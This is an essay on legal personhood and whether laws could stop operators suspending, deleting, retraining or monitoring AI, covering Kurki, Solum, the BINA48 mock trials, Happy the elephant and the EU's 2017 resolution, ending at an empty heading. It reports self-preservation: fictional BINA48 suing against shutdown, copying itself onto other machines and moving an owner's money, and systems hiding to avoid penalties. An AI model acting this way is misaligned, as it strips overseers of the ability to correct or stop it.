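# Legal Personhood, Personhood Bans and the Lawfulness of Shutting Down AI

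## What legal personhood is, and which parts of it could stop a shutdown

Legal personhood is the status that allows an entity to hold rights or bear duties in its own name. Human beings, companies, states and many associations have it, but AI systems do not. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reports that wherever the law has ruled on the matter, it classifies AI systems as objects rather than subjects. Subjects hold rights and duties, and they own and use objects. When an object does damage, responsibility normally falls on a subject, such as a manufacturer under product liability or the owner of an animal.

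Because an AI system is property, its owner may suspend, delete, retrain or monitor it without asking permission from anyone acting on its behalf. Suspending a system stops it but keeps its state and its model weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves), so that it can run again later. Deleting it permanently destroys the weights or the state. "Shutdown" covers both suspension and deletion. Retraining changes the weights, and monitoring means reading the system's inputs, outputs and internal computations.

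This freedom is limited by duties the owner owes to other people, none of which exists to protect the model for its own sake. A party to a lawsuit must keep relevant evidence, which would include a model's weights if they were relevant to the case. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York, hearing copyright claims against OpenAI, ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. A contract with a customer can also oblige a company to keep a model available. Other rules can require a company to delete a model or withdraw it from use. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete the models and algorithms it had developed from its users' photos and videos. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to use its powers under the EU's AI Act to make the provider of a general-purpose model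 restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. These measures limit users' access to the model but need not destroy its weights.

### Two kinds of person

Most legal systems recognise two kinds of legal person. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) describes natural persons as those whom the law recognises simply because they are human, and juridical persons as non-human entities to which the law grants certain rights and duties. A company is the standard example. According to Alexander and colleagues, the law recognises natural persons, who exist whether or not any official has registered them, but creates juridical ones.

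An AI system with a company's status and one with a human being's status would both be "legal persons", but an operator who wanted to delete them would face quite different obstacles. A legislature can abolish a legal status it created, and the law has long had a procedure, dissolution, for ending a company. By contrast, the state cannot withdraw a natural person's rights at will. Alexander and colleagues note that, in international practice, recognition as a natural person automatically brings a right to life, due process and freedom from slavery.

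Chesterman argues that most states could give AI systems legal personality, but that no state is required to. He argues that all states should refrain for now, because a new class of legal person would make it less clear who is accountable.

### What makes something a person

Lawyers agree in most cases about which entities are legal persons, but not about what makes an entity one. The usual account is that a person is anything with legal rights or duties. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, finds the classic statement of this view in a 1909 book by the American jurist John Chipman Gray, and a similar one in the work of his contemporary John Salmond. Both held that an entity with only rights or only duties was still a person, and that it did not have to be human. Other versions of the theory require both rights and duties, which awkwardly excludes infants, or treat personhood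 as the capacity to acquire rights later.

The legal philosopher Visa Kurki calls this family of theories the Orthodox View and rejects it. Kurki argues in *Legal Personhood* (2023) that the view gives wrong answers once a right is defined. On one leading theory, a creature has a right when somebody else's duty serves its interests. Laws against cruelty then give animals rights, so the Orthodox View makes animals persons, though courts and lawyers class them as things. On the rival theory, to have a right is to be able to control somebody else's duty, for instance by enforcing or waiving it. Infants cannot do this, so they would have no rights, and the Orthodox View would struggle to count them as persons, which everyone agrees they are.

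Kurki's alternative, the Bundle Theory, treats personhood as a cluster of separable "incidents", meaning the rights, powers and liabilities that usually go together in a person. Even a newborn holds the passive incidents: protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity; the capacity to own property; freedom from being owned; standing (the entitlement to bring a claim before a court); and recognition as the victim of a crime or a tort (a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation). The active incidents are the power to act in law without a representative, as an adult does when signing a contract, and responsibility for one's crimes and torts. No single incident is necessary or sufficient for personhood.

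Kurki concedes that the Bundle Theory has drawbacks. It makes the boundaries of personhood vague, and it takes longer to explain than "whoever has rights or duties". Raffael Fasel has proposed keeping the simple definition but counting only fundamental rights. Whatever its merits as a definition, though, the Bundle Theory is more useful than the Orthodox View for deciding whether a system may lawfully be switched off. On the Orthodox View, if an AI system is a person, we know only that it has at least one right or duty, which might be a duty to pay tax. With the Bundle Theory, we at least start from the right question, namely which incidents the system has.

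*The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (Kurki 2019) argues that an AI system could be a purely passive legal person, as an infant is, only if it had "ultimate value", meaning that it mattered for its own sake. Any other system could be a person only by bearing duties or exercising legal powers. Many writers reject this limit and think a legislature can make anything a legal person. Protections of life and liberty are among the passive incidents of personhood, so if Kurki is right, the case for giving them to an AI system depends largely on whether the system matters morally, while the case for letting it trade or pay damages does not.

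### From Solum's trustee to a made-to-measure bundle

The debate about legal personhood for AI usually starts from *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (Solum, 1992), although other writers had touched on the question before. Solum, a law professor, used two thought experiments. In the first, a program gradually takes over the work of a trustee, the person who manages property for somebody else's benefit. It begins by advising a human trustee, then makes the investment decisions, and finally someone setting up a trust wants to appoint the program itself to save the human's fee. One objection to appointing it is that it could not compensate the trust if it breached its duties. Another is that it might lack the judgment some disputes need.

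In the second experiment, an AI system claims constitutional rights. A lawyer sues its owner on its behalf under the Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which abolished slavery and involuntary servitude. Solum considers replies the owner might make, including that the system has no consciousness, feelings or free will. Several of these are hard to settle in advance. Solum suspects that jurors would be swayed more by their daily dealings with such systems than by philosophical argument about them. No system in 1992 came close to raising the question seriously, and the article presents the case as speculation.

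The two thought experiments involve very different parts of legal personhood. The AI trustee needs to be able to hold property and be liable for its mistakes, and neither prevents a shutdown. The AI claiming constitutional rights challenges its owner's title, and with it the owner's legal basis for deleting or retraining it. Solum recognized that the bundle of rights and duties varies with the entity, as it already does between companies and human beings. He also considered the worry that AI persons might take over, and answered that if the danger were real, the remedy would be not to create such systems. But once they exist, the remaining remedy is to stop them.

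*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), a more recent paper by Google DeepMind researchers, treats personhood as a variable bundle. It proposes that we stop asking what an AI system really is and ask instead which obligations would be useful to attach to it. The model is Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom's research on property, which showed that communities split ownership into parts, so that a villager might be entitled to farm a plot but not to sell it. Personhood could be split in the same way. One of the paper's examples is "sanctionability without suffrage", meaning that an AI could be sanctioned but could not vote.

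In one of their cases, personhood would help people stop an AI, and in another it would make shutdown harder. The first is an AI agent that earns enough to pay its own server costs and keeps running for years after its owner has died. It then causes harm, and there is nobody to sue. Maritime law has long dealt with a similar problem, since ships can do great damage while their owners are far away or hidden behind shell companies. A court can arrest the ship itself and have it sold to pay the claim. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could similarly seize the agent's working capital or order the "arrest" of its core software. The second case starts from the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which received legal personhood in 2017 in recognition of its place as an ancestor of the local Māori people. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI "elder" that has taught a community's children and kept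 its history for generations, and whose people come to feel that they owe it care. A legal duty to provide that care would be an obstacle to deletion, and probably to heavy retraining too.

Alexander and colleagues read the law of ships differently. They say an action against a ship lets a court deal with property when the owner is absent or unknown, without giving the ship standing or treating it as any kind of person. They likewise think a river remains an object, and that the legal person is an organisation connected with it. If they are right about ships, the argument for AI personhood from ownerless agents is weaker than it seems, because a court could take control of the software in the same way without treating it as a person.

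### The incidents, one by one

The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished claim-rights, which put somebody else under a duty, from liberties, which do not. Kurki illustrates a liberty with a woman who is free to look at her neighbour's garden, while the neighbour is free to put up a fence. Similarly, an AI system might be at liberty to run without anyone having a duty to supply it with electricity and processors.

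AI systems hold none of these incidents today, so the entries in the table are inferences from what each incident protects in a human or a company. Each entry assumes that the system has the incident in the left-hand column and no other protection.

| Incident | Suspension | Deletion | Retraining | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Little effect | Delay, through an injunction | Delay, through an injunction | Little effect |
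| Guardian or next friend | Can sue while the system is off | Can sue beforehand | Can sue, or consent | Can sue, or consent |
| Property in money or other assets | No | No | No | No |
| Property in its own weights and hardware | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it needs access to them |
| Contract | Only if the terms cover it | Only if the terms cover it | Only if the terms cover it | Only if the terms cover it |
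| Tort claims | Makes it costly | Weak, since the claimant is gone | Makes it costly | Makes it costly if the law counts it as a harm |
| Bodily integrity | No, if weights and state stay intact | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Liberty | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | In part |
| Life or continued existence | No, if a restart remains possible | Yes | Only if it amounts to replacement | No |
| Privacy | No | No | In part, if it uses private records | Yes |
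| Freedom from servitude | Removes the owner's title, but creates no duty to keep it running | Removes the owner's title | Removes the owner's title | Removes the owner's title |
| Liability for its own acts | No; a court might order it | No; a court might order it | No; a court might order it | No; a court might order it |

Standing only lets a claimant bring a case, and the claimant still needs a right to enforce. But standing can delay a shutdown, because a judge may issue an injunction, an order that forbids or requires an act, that lasts until the case is decided. Before granting one, American courts ask whether the claimant would otherwise suffer harm that no later judgment could repair. Deletion fits that description well, but suspension fits it poorly because a suspended system can be restarted.

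A guardian, or next friend, is someone allowed to act in court for a party that cannot act for itself. For AI systems, having a guardian may matter more than having standing, because a suspended system cannot file anything. A guardian can also make intervention easier. Parents can consent to surgery on their children, and a guardian with similar powers might agree to retraining that the system itself would refuse. The outcome would then depend largely on who appoints the guardian and whose interests the guardian must serve.

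Whether property rights could stop a shutdown depends on what the system owns. A bank account gives it no protection, since shutting the system down leaves the account untouched. Solum raised the possibility that an AI person might own the hardware and software on which it runs. Anyone else who wiped those machines would then be destroying the system's property. Even this right has exceptions. A court can seize an owner's goods to pay a judgment, and in the United States the government can take property if it pays compensation, a protection companies already have. A system that rented its servers would have less protection, since the provider could cut it off when it could no longer pay.

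An AI system that could make contracts might buy ten years of hosting with a promise that nobody will alter its weights. If the provider broke the promise, a court in a common-law country would usually award money rather than order the provider to perform, so the contract would make a shutdown more expensive without forbidding it. Taking part in contracts also does not require personhood. Chesterman points out that trading programs already conclude deals on behalf of people, under statutes that validate the deal and bind the human or company behind it.

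The remedy for a tort is also money, and under the old common law a personal injury claim ended when the victim died. Legislatures had to create wrongful death claims by statute. Unless a legislature did the same for AI systems, an operator might owe damages for wrongly suspending a system but nothing for erasing it.

Bodily integrity is easy to picture for a robot, and Kurki suggests that a robot could have rights against damage to its physical form. For a model that runs in a data centre, the nearest thing to a body is its weights. A right to bodily integrity would then affect retraining most directly, because retraining changes the weights. This would be a serious matter for developers, who retrain their models to correct faults. Suspension leaves the weights unchanged, and monitoring only reads them, although one could argue that reading a system's internal states is closer to a medical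 examination than to watching someone in the street.

The right to liberty is the incident of personhood most likely to hinder suspending an AI, because suspension is more like detention than killing. The law allows people to be detained under certain conditions and procedures, so a right to liberty would regulate suspension but not necessarily prohibit it.

A right to life, or to continued existence, applies mainly to deletion. Suspending a system would respect the right as long as its weights and state survive and it has a realistic chance of being restarted, but leaving it off forever might not. Retraining is harder to classify, because a small correction leaves the same system in existence but enough changes amount to replacing it. The right's effect also depends on which entity holds it. Leibo and colleagues consider long-running agents that remember past interactions, not the underlying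 models, and one model can power thousands of such agents. If the agent is the person, wiping its memory might end its existence even if all the weights survive, while deleting one of several identical copies might not end any person's existence.

A right to privacy restricts monitoring and has almost no bearing on shutdown. It could still be among the parts of legal personhood most troublesome for safety, because an operator who is not allowed to look inside a system is less likely to learn that it needs to be shut down.

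In Solum's second experiment, an AI claims freedom from servitude. If the claim succeeded, the former owner could no longer justify any of the four acts by claiming ownership. The state would keep its powers over the system, as it does over free human beings. Abolishing ownership would not by itself oblige the former owner to keep paying for electricity, and if nobody chose to run the freed system, it would in effect be suspended without anyone violating its right.

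### Liability without protection, and protection without personhood

Liability, the last entry in the table, does not protect an AI system from shutdown and may even supply a new ground for it. Kurki's 2019 chapter considers disabling an AI system as a penalty for breaking the law. It argues that this could deter even a system with no self-interest, because the system would recognize that it could not achieve its goals once disabled and would avoid conduct that leads to the penalty. Reprogramming and destruction are other possible penalties. But the same reasoning gives the system a reason to hide or resist, and the threat then works only if someone has the power to carry it out. A defendant with no assets cannot pay fines, so proposals to make AI systems liable tend to add the capacity to own property. As the table shows, that capacity need not protect the system's existence either.

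Slavery in the United States is a grim example of liability without protection. Enslaved people were property, and courts generally treated them as nonpersons, yet the criminal law held them responsible for their acts. Liebman cites *United States v. Amy*, an 1859 case in which Chief Justice Roger Taney held that an enslaved woman was a "person" under a federal law against stealing mail. Taney wrote of the slave, "He is a person, and also property." Kurki makes a related point with an imaginary woman who can sign contracts and own a house, but whom anyone may kill without consequence. Kurki thinks it would be strange to call her a legal person, while a defender of the Orthodox View has to say that she is one. Under either view, she has no legal protection against being killed.

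The law can protect animals without making them legal persons. Anticruelty laws shield them from some kinds of harm, and people can leave money in trust for a pet's care, but animals remain property. Liebman's example of an anticruelty law comes from Idaho, one of the states whose statutes deny personhood to both animals and AI systems. Kurki's 2019 chapter applies the idea to machines with a hypothetical in which people come to believe that household robots feel pain, and the legislature passes a Robot Welfare Act against gratuitous cruelty to them. The robots would then have rights, if they matter for their own sake, but on the Bundle Theory they would not yet be persons. They would probably become persons if nobody could own them and the law gave them wide protections, for instance by treating an attempt to shut one down as attempted homicide. The example does not distinguish suspension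 from deletion, but a legislature adopting such a law would need to, because only deletion is irreversible.

A law to preserve AI systems could take the same modest form. It might forbid companies to delete the weights of certain models and have a regulator enforce the ban, while the models remained property. Companies could still lawfully suspend, retrain and monitor the models unless the statute restricted that too. Because the duty would come from an ordinary statute, the legislature could add an emergency exception or repeal the law. That would be much harder if the models held a natural person's right to life.

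## Going to court for a non-human: the BINA48 mock trial and the case of Happy the elephant

On 16 September 2003, lawyers held a mock trial at an International Bar Association meeting in San Francisco over whether a company could disconnect BINA48, a fictional computer that had asked to stay on. A robot built some years later has the same name. As of December 2026, there is no public record of a real court ruling on such a request, but courts have ruled on many similar petitions for animals. The best known concerned Happy, an elephant in the Bronx Zoo.

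### The computer that asked for an injunction

The mock trial assumed that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2020, according to the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine. *Plaintiff's Brief* (Rothblatt, 2006) gives the fullest account. Its author, Martine Rothblatt, was BINA48's lawyer and also edited the journal that published it. In the story, the Exabit Corporation had trained BINA48 to answer customer-service calls, empathise with callers and pass for human. BINA48 also earned money by answering questions online and had saved more than $10,000. When Exabit decided to disconnect it and change its hardware and software, BINA48 emailed several lawyers, saying the changes would leave it with a different personality. Its request therefore covered retraining as well as shutdown.

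BINA48's lawyers made three alternative claims: battery, intentional infliction of emotional distress, and animal cruelty. They argued that the harm was imminent, that money could not make up for the loss of awareness and life, and that BINA48 would probably win at trial. They added that Exabit would lose little by waiting, since the computer was still doing its job. According to the Law Gazette, the company replied that a computer can only simulate feelings.

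The audience acted as the jury and voted for the injunction. Joseph McMenamin, the lawyer playing the judge, overruled them. Fonseca-Klein (2006), who argued Exabit's side at a later hearing, quotes the ruling: "I do not think that standing was in fact created by the legislature." McMenamin doubted that a court could create standing on its own. But he put his order on hold so that BINA48's lawyers could appeal. Both Rothblatt and the Law Gazette report that this stopped Exabit from switching the computer off in the meantime.

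In a real American case, the judge would decide whether to grant an injunction, so a sympathetic jury would have no vote. A judge who refused the injunction could not protect the claimant by suspending the refusal, because there would still be no order in force against the owner. The judge would have to issue a separate injunction lasting until the appeal court rules, as judges sometimes do when the thing in dispute would otherwise be gone before the appeal. An AI system with a weak claim might therefore gain a good deal of time, which may be all its supporters need if they are also lobbying to change the law.

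The organisers continued the story at two later events in Florida. By December 2005 the fictional BINA48 had lost its California appeals, learned that Exabit was about to decommission it, and moved itself to a second Exabit computer in Florida, overwriting the standby software there. It now also claimed constitutional rights, including freedom from servitude, as the AI in Solum's thought experiment did. Fonseca-Klein answered that no court had ever held BINA48 to be a person and no statute treated it as one. Of the two judges, David Silverman would have denied standing until "flesh and blood voting people" changed their minds about conscious machines, and Anthony Dutton disagreed. They referred the case to an imaginary appeal court.

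BINA48 was the defendant in the 2006 mock trial, *Charlie Fairfax v. BINA48*, and Fonseca-Klein now argued for the computer. A customer who had bought the system threatened to unplug it, then accused it of moving $10 million out of his reach. It had meanwhile transferred itself to online storage. Natale (2007), acting as judge, proposed to treat BINA48 as a "quasi-person" for jurisdictional purposes, but to let the case continue only if experts and a hearing found it conscious and competent. Natale also doubted that BINA48 could avoid a tax bill by claiming to be mere property.

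These sequels are fiction, but they raise a problem that elephant cases do not, because an AI system might be able to copy itself elsewhere while the case goes on. An injunction against the owner restrains only the owner, so a judge who wants to preserve such a system would also have to contain it, for example by allowing the owner to suspend it or run it without a network connection. An owner who expects the system to escape also has a reason to shut it down before anyone reaches the court.

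### Happy's petition

In 2018 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American organisation that wants courts to recognise some animals as legal persons, petitioned for habeas corpus on Happy's behalf. Courts use this procedure to test whether a detention is lawful. Happy had lived at the zoo for about 45 years and was kept apart from the zoo's only other elephant because the two did not get on. The organisation argued that an animal as intelligent and autonomous as Happy had a right to liberty, and it asked the court to send her to a sanctuary, preferably one the organisation chose. It did not allege cruelty or a breach of welfare law. Its experts described the memory, self-awareness and empathy of elephants in general but did not comment on Happy's own condition. The zoo's chief veterinarian warned that moving her could endanger her health.

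Happy lost her case, *In the Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Breheny*, in the New York Court of Appeals in June 2022 by a vote of 5–2 (Wills, *Case Commentary Nonhuman Rights Project Inc. v Breheny*, 2022). Chief Judge Janet DiFiore wrote for the majority that habeas corpus protects human beings "because they are humans", so no degree of intelligence could qualify an animal for it. Verdict's *New York's High Court Rejects a Habeas Corpus Petition* (2022) calls the majority's reasoning "largely circular". The charge is fair on this point, because the question was whether a non-human could have the right, and the majority answered that the right belongs to humans.

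The majority also said that legal personhood often goes with the capacity to bear duties, which animals lack. This argument would be weaker against an AI system, which might be able to follow legal rules and pay damages. The organisation had pointed out that companies are persons without being human. DiFiore answered that companies are constructs through which human beings act, that they bear duties in exchange for rights, and that even they cannot use habeas corpus, since nobody can hold a company in custody. On that reasoning, an AI system with a company's legal status would still have no right to liberty that it could use to resist suspension.

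The requested remedy was also a problem. In New York, habeas corpus normally leads to immediate release, but Happy's lawyers wanted her moved from one enclosure to another. The nearest equivalent for an AI would be an order to hand its weights to a different host. BINA48's lawyers avoided this problem by asking only that Exabit leave the computer alone.

DiFiore gave most weight to the consequences of a ruling for Happy, which she said would have an "enormous destabilizing impact on modern society" because farmers, pet owners and medical researchers would all have to defend what they do with animals. She also argued that courts would have no standard for deciding which species qualified, who could sue for them, or when confinement was unjust. A ruling for one AI system would raise similar questions about other models and about every copy of the same model.

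Judge Rowan Wilson's dissent begins with the history of habeas corpus, which courts had used to free enslaved people when the law still classed them as property, and to help women and children who then had no separate legal existence. Wilson concluded that habeas corpus could apply to Happy even though she was owned and lacked a statutory right, and that whether she was a "person" was beside the point. He accepted that humans should have greater rights than elephants, "if only because we make the rules". The majority called the comparison with enslaved people "odious". Judge Jenny Rivera, the other dissenter, based the right to liberty on Happy's autonomy. The majority complained that Rivera had not defined the term.

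Wilson would have had the trial court weigh the value of releasing Happy against the value her confinement had for the zoo and society. The majority objected that the outcome would then depend on a judge's personal view of where the animal would be better off, when a habeas court is supposed to ask only whether the detention is lawful. If a court ever applied Wilson's test to an AI system, public safety would weigh in the owner's favour, so even this approach, the more favourable one for Happy, could still allow a dangerous system to be kept switched off.

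Neither opinion left much of a role for a test of mental capacities like the one in *Do Androids Dream?* (Hubbard, 2011), which considers a computer that asks to be treated as a person. Hubbard argues that the computer should have a legal right to personhood if it can think and communicate in complex ways, has a sense of self and cares about its own plan for its life, and can live in a community with others on the basis of at least mutual self-interest. Under the majority's reasoning in Happy's case, a machine could meet all these conditions and still lose because it was not human.

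Later American rulings have gone the same way. The Colorado Supreme Court unanimously rejected a petition for five zoo elephants in January 2025. In Hawaii, a trial court dismissed a petition for Mari and Vaigai, two elephants at the Honolulu Zoo, because common-law habeas corpus is only for humans, as Aloha State Daily's *Are elephants people?* (2026) reports. The Hawaii Intermediate Court of Appeals' *Summary Disposition Order* (2026) upheld the dismissal in January 2026. A law blog post on that ruling, *Hawaii Court of Appeals Elephants Are Not Persons* (2026), complains that such cases delay justice for other litigants in a court where appeals already take two to three years. But in June the Hawaii Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, and its *Order Accepting Application for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) promised oral argument. A win for the elephants would end a run of American defeats.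 Outside the United States, a judge in Mendoza, Argentina, granted habeas corpus in 2016 to a chimpanzee called Cecilia, who then went to a sanctuary in Brazil.

### What a court would need before it blocked a deletion

Suppose a developer announces that it will delete a model's weights in ten days, and somebody sues in the model's name in a US federal court. For the court to hear the case, the Constitution requires that the plaintiff face a concrete injury that the defendant is causing and the court can remedy. A law must also allow the plaintiff to sue.

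The difference between these requirements decided *Naruto v. Slater*. In 2011 Naruto, a crested macaque in Indonesia, took pictures of himself with the photographer David Slater's camera. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) sued Slater for copyright infringement on the monkey's behalf. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that Naruto met the constitutional requirement but still could not sue, because the Copyright Act does not expressly let animals do so. It followed its own 2004 decision in a suit brought for the world's whales and dolphins, where it had said that Congress could authorise suits in an animal's name, as it can for companies and ships. By the same logic, Congress could probably let an AI system sue, but a judge would not read that permission into a statute that does not mention AI.

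State courts have their own rules, which can be just as strict. In *Justice v. Vercher*, a neglected horse named Justice sued his former owner in Oregon through a guardian. Liebman lists it as one of the few cases in which judges had to decide directly who is a person. The state's appeals court ruled in 2022 that an animal cannot be a party to a lawsuit, although Oregon's criminal law still protected the horse against neglect.

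Even with standing, the model would need a legal right that deletion would violate. Such a right is hard to find in existing law, as BINA48's claims show. Battery is harmful or offensive contact with a person's body, so the claim depends on the personhood that the claimant is trying to establish. The Fourteenth Amendment, which Rothblatt relied on in 2005, restricts governments and would not bind a private company like Exabit. The Thirteenth Amendment does bind private parties, but a company that deletes a system is not forcing it to work. The animal cruelty claim would need a statute whose definition of "animal" covered a computer. A right to continued existence would fit deletion much better, but no legislature has given one to an AI system.

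Before granting a preliminary injunction, which applies until trial, a judge also considers whether the claimant is likely to win, whether it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, how the hardship to each side compares, and what the public interest requires. Deletion is irreparable, but a judge might doubt that it harms the model at all, and the developer could often remove the urgency by promising to keep the weights. Anthropic made such a promise in November 2025 for its publicly released models, for at least as long as the company exists. A judge in doubt could order the developer to keep the weights, which are cheap to store, while leaving it free to suspend the model. A demand to keep the model running, or to leave it unaltered, would be much harder to justify.

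Public safety can outweigh even a harm that the court accepts as irreparable. In 2008 the US Supreme Court lifted restrictions that lower courts had placed on naval sonar to protect whales, holding that the navy's need for realistic training outweighed any harm the environmental groups had shown. A developer that could show its model was dangerous could argue similarly against keeping it running. The argument would be weaker against keeping an offline copy of the weights, unless somebody might steal them. The claimant may also have to put up money to compensate the developer if the injunction turns out to be unjustified. BINA48 had savings, but most systems would depend on human supporters for the money.

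Those supporters might do better to sue on their own behalf. In 1998 a federal appeals court in Washington allowed a regular zoo visitor to challenge federal rules on the treatment of primates, because seeing the animals in poor conditions had distressed him. He did not need to show that a primate was a person. A user who had paid for access to a model could sue under the contract, though the usual remedy would be money. If a legislature banned the deletion of certain models, it could let users enforce the ban in their own names.

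### Who would speak for the machine

An AI model cannot file legal arguments in an American court in its own name, even if it can write them, so a guardian or next friend would have to file them. A court can appoint a guardian for a child or an adult who lacks capacity. The guardian must serve that person's interests, and the court can remove the guardian. A next friend acts for someone in a single case. The US Supreme Court set out the requirements for next friends in *Whitmore v. Arkansas* (1990), in which one death-row prisoner tried to appeal for another who had chosen not to. A next friend must explain why the party cannot act for itself and must be truly dedicated to its best interests. The Court suggested that a next friend may also need some significant relationship with the party. The prisoner's attempt failed because the other man was competent to make his own choice.

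Under this rule, if a court found an AI system competent and the system said it accepted deletion, a campaigner could not overrule it as next friend. But a developer can train a system to say that it accepts deletion, so the court would have to decide how much weight to give that answer, as it would with a ward whose guardian had coached them.

PETA's conduct in the monkey case shows why courts are wary of volunteers who sue on an animal's behalf. While the appeal was pending, PETA settled with Slater, who agreed to give a quarter of his future earnings from the pictures to charities that protect macaques. Both asked the court to drop the case, but the judges refused. They found no sign that PETA had a closer relationship with Naruto than with any other animal, and they suspected it of using him for its own ends. They also held that an animal cannot have a next friend unless Congress provides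 for one.

Laws on rivers avoid much of this trouble by settling in advance who the guardian is. New Zealand's Whanganui River, which Leibo and colleagues use as a model for an AI "elder", has two guardians, who must both act for the river. The Crown nominates one, and the Māori tribes with interests in the river nominate the other. Spain's 2022 law on the Mar Menor, a polluted saltwater lagoon, instead lets any person sue on its behalf. In India, a court acted rather than a legislature. The High Court of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons in March 2017 and named state officials as their guardians. The state objected, asking among other things whether those officials would have to pay flood victims, and India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling that July.

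If an AI had a guardian like the Whanganui's, its developer could discuss a planned deletion or retraining with someone entitled to agree to it. Under the Spanish rule, even if the developer reached an agreement with one group, another could still sue.

Several kinds of people might want the role. Users have the closest thing to a personal relationship with a system, and some are strongly attached. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, it restored the model for paying subscribers within days after users protested. But a user who wants to keep a companion may not be acting in the companion's interest. Campaign groups would bring money and legal skill, but also their own aims. The goals of one such group, the United Foundation of AI Rights, include protection from deletion. The developer knows the system best but also wants to delete it.

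Sethe, Yudkowsky and Sega (2006) published lectures from the 2005 BINA48 event in *The Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness*, and Sethe's lecture addressed this problem by analogy with parenthood. The law lets parents decide for their children because they brought them into being, are likely to care about their welfare, and invest time and money in raising them. Sethe pointed out that, with an AI system, each of these reasons may apply to different people. He suggested dividing parental rights among them, much as co-authors share a work, and giving more weight to a commitment to educate the system than to having paid for its creation. He also compared AI systems with teenagers, whom English law may allow to make some medical decisions before they can vote, and thought that an AI might one day refuse treatment for itself. That could mean a right to refuse retraining by its developer. But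 Sethe would have let the creators hold a system to the purpose they built it for until it had matured and committed itself to repaying its debt to them.

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who believed that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient, told *Wired* that he had invited a lawyer to his house at LaMDA's request. He said that LaMDA retained the lawyer, who filed papers on its behalf until Google sent him a cease-and-desist letter. Google denied sending one, and there is no public record of a court case.

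Stephen Thaler's lawsuits, which people sometimes cite as cases about AI rights, sought rights for Thaler himself. He sued in his own name after US agencies refused to recognise an AI system as an author or inventor, and lost. In *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI*, Forrest (2024), a former federal judge, discusses this litigation together with the Copyright Office's refusal to protect the AI-generated pictures in a book by Kris Kashtanova. Forrest notes that both disputes depended on the wording of statutes and did not settle the legal status of AI.

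### Is it a matter for legislatures?

McMenamin ruled against BINA48 because he thought a change of this size should come from a legislature, and the New York majority ruled against Happy partly for the same reason. There is a good practical argument for this view, since a judge hears two parties and decides one dispute, while a legislature can say which systems a law covers, appoint a guardian, and write in an exception for emergencies. New Zealand's parliament settled many of these details for the Whanganui River, and the Indian ruling ran into trouble partly because the judges could not.

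The argument is strongest when the claim depends on a statute, as Naruto's did. If Congress has not let animals sue for copyright infringement, a court that lets them do so is rewriting the law. The argument is weaker for habeas corpus, which judges developed themselves. DiFiore conceded in her opinion that courts define its scope and that legislation cannot curtail it. Wilson saw no reason why judges who had extended it to people without legal rights should now wait for permission. A legislature also cannot make the final decision on a constitutional claim, such as the one BINA48 made under the Thirteenth Amendment, because interpreting the Constitution is the courts' job.

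Forrest expects judges to face these questions whether or not legislatures have acted, and argues that if nobody can tell whether a system is sentient, the AI should get the benefit of the doubt. This argument has some appeal as a reason to preserve weights for a few months, because storage costs little and deletion is final. It is a poor reason to keep a possibly dangerous system running, because uncertainty about whether the system can suffer does not reduce the risk to people.

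Liebman objects to judicial deference on different grounds. Courts assume that a legislature will consider the matter carefully, but Liebman argues that the debates behind the Idaho and Utah nonpersonhood statutes relied on misinformation and confused ideas about what a legal person is. He urges courts not to pass common-law questions of personhood to legislatures. But poor debates do not make a statute invalid. A judge in either state who received BINA48's request today would have to apply the statute unless the judge found that it did not cover the claim or was unconstitutional.

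## The European Parliament's 2017 proposal for electronic persons

The best-known legislative proposal to give machines a legal status is the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution that passed on 16 February 2017 by more than three votes to one. In it, the Parliament asked the European Commission to consider whether the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons". Many people mistakenly came to believe that the EU had granted robots rights or was about to. The Parliament cannot normally propose EU legislation itself, so it was asking the Commission to do so, and its request about electronic persons concerned who should pay when a robot causes damage.

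Press coverage encouraged the mistake. After a committee backed the text in January 2017, The Independent ran the headline *EU to vote on declaring robots to be ‘electronic persons’*. A roboticist wrote in Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU’s draft report on robotics* (2017) that it was a great shame most reports had led with personhood, because the text had much else to recommend it, including a code of ethics for engineers.

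### The liability problem

Under EU product liability law at the time, a manufacturer had to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it had not been careless, but the injured person had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Where that law did not apply, a victim usually had to show that somebody could have foreseen and avoided the harm. The Parliament worried that a robot that learns from its own experience might hurt someone even though it had left the factory without a defect and nobody could have predicted what it would do. In that case, it thought, the traditional rules would provide no way to identify anyone who had to pay.

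The same passage concedes that the law could make manufacturers, operators, owners or users strictly liable, meaning without proof of fault. This greatly weakens the case for a new kind of person. If the problem is that no human is clearly responsible, a legislature can make one responsible, as the law already does for harm caused by animals.

The Parliament listed six options for the Commission to examine in its impact assessment of a future law. Five of them concerned insurance and compensation. Producers or owners might have to insure their robots, as drivers insure cars. A compensation fund might pay where no insurance applied, and its contributors might get limited liability in return. There might be one fund for all smart robots or one for each category. Each robot would have a number in an EU register, where anyone dealing with it could look up its fund, the contributors and any limit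 on liability for damage to property.

The last option the Parliament asked the Commission to consider was a specific legal status for robots "in the long run". At least the most advanced autonomous robots could then become electronic persons "responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The status might "possibly" extend to other cases in which robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties. For the present, the Parliament said, "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". An annex setting out what the Parliament wanted in the new directive included compulsory insurance, a fund and a register, but not electronic personality.

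### What the Parliament removed from the first draft

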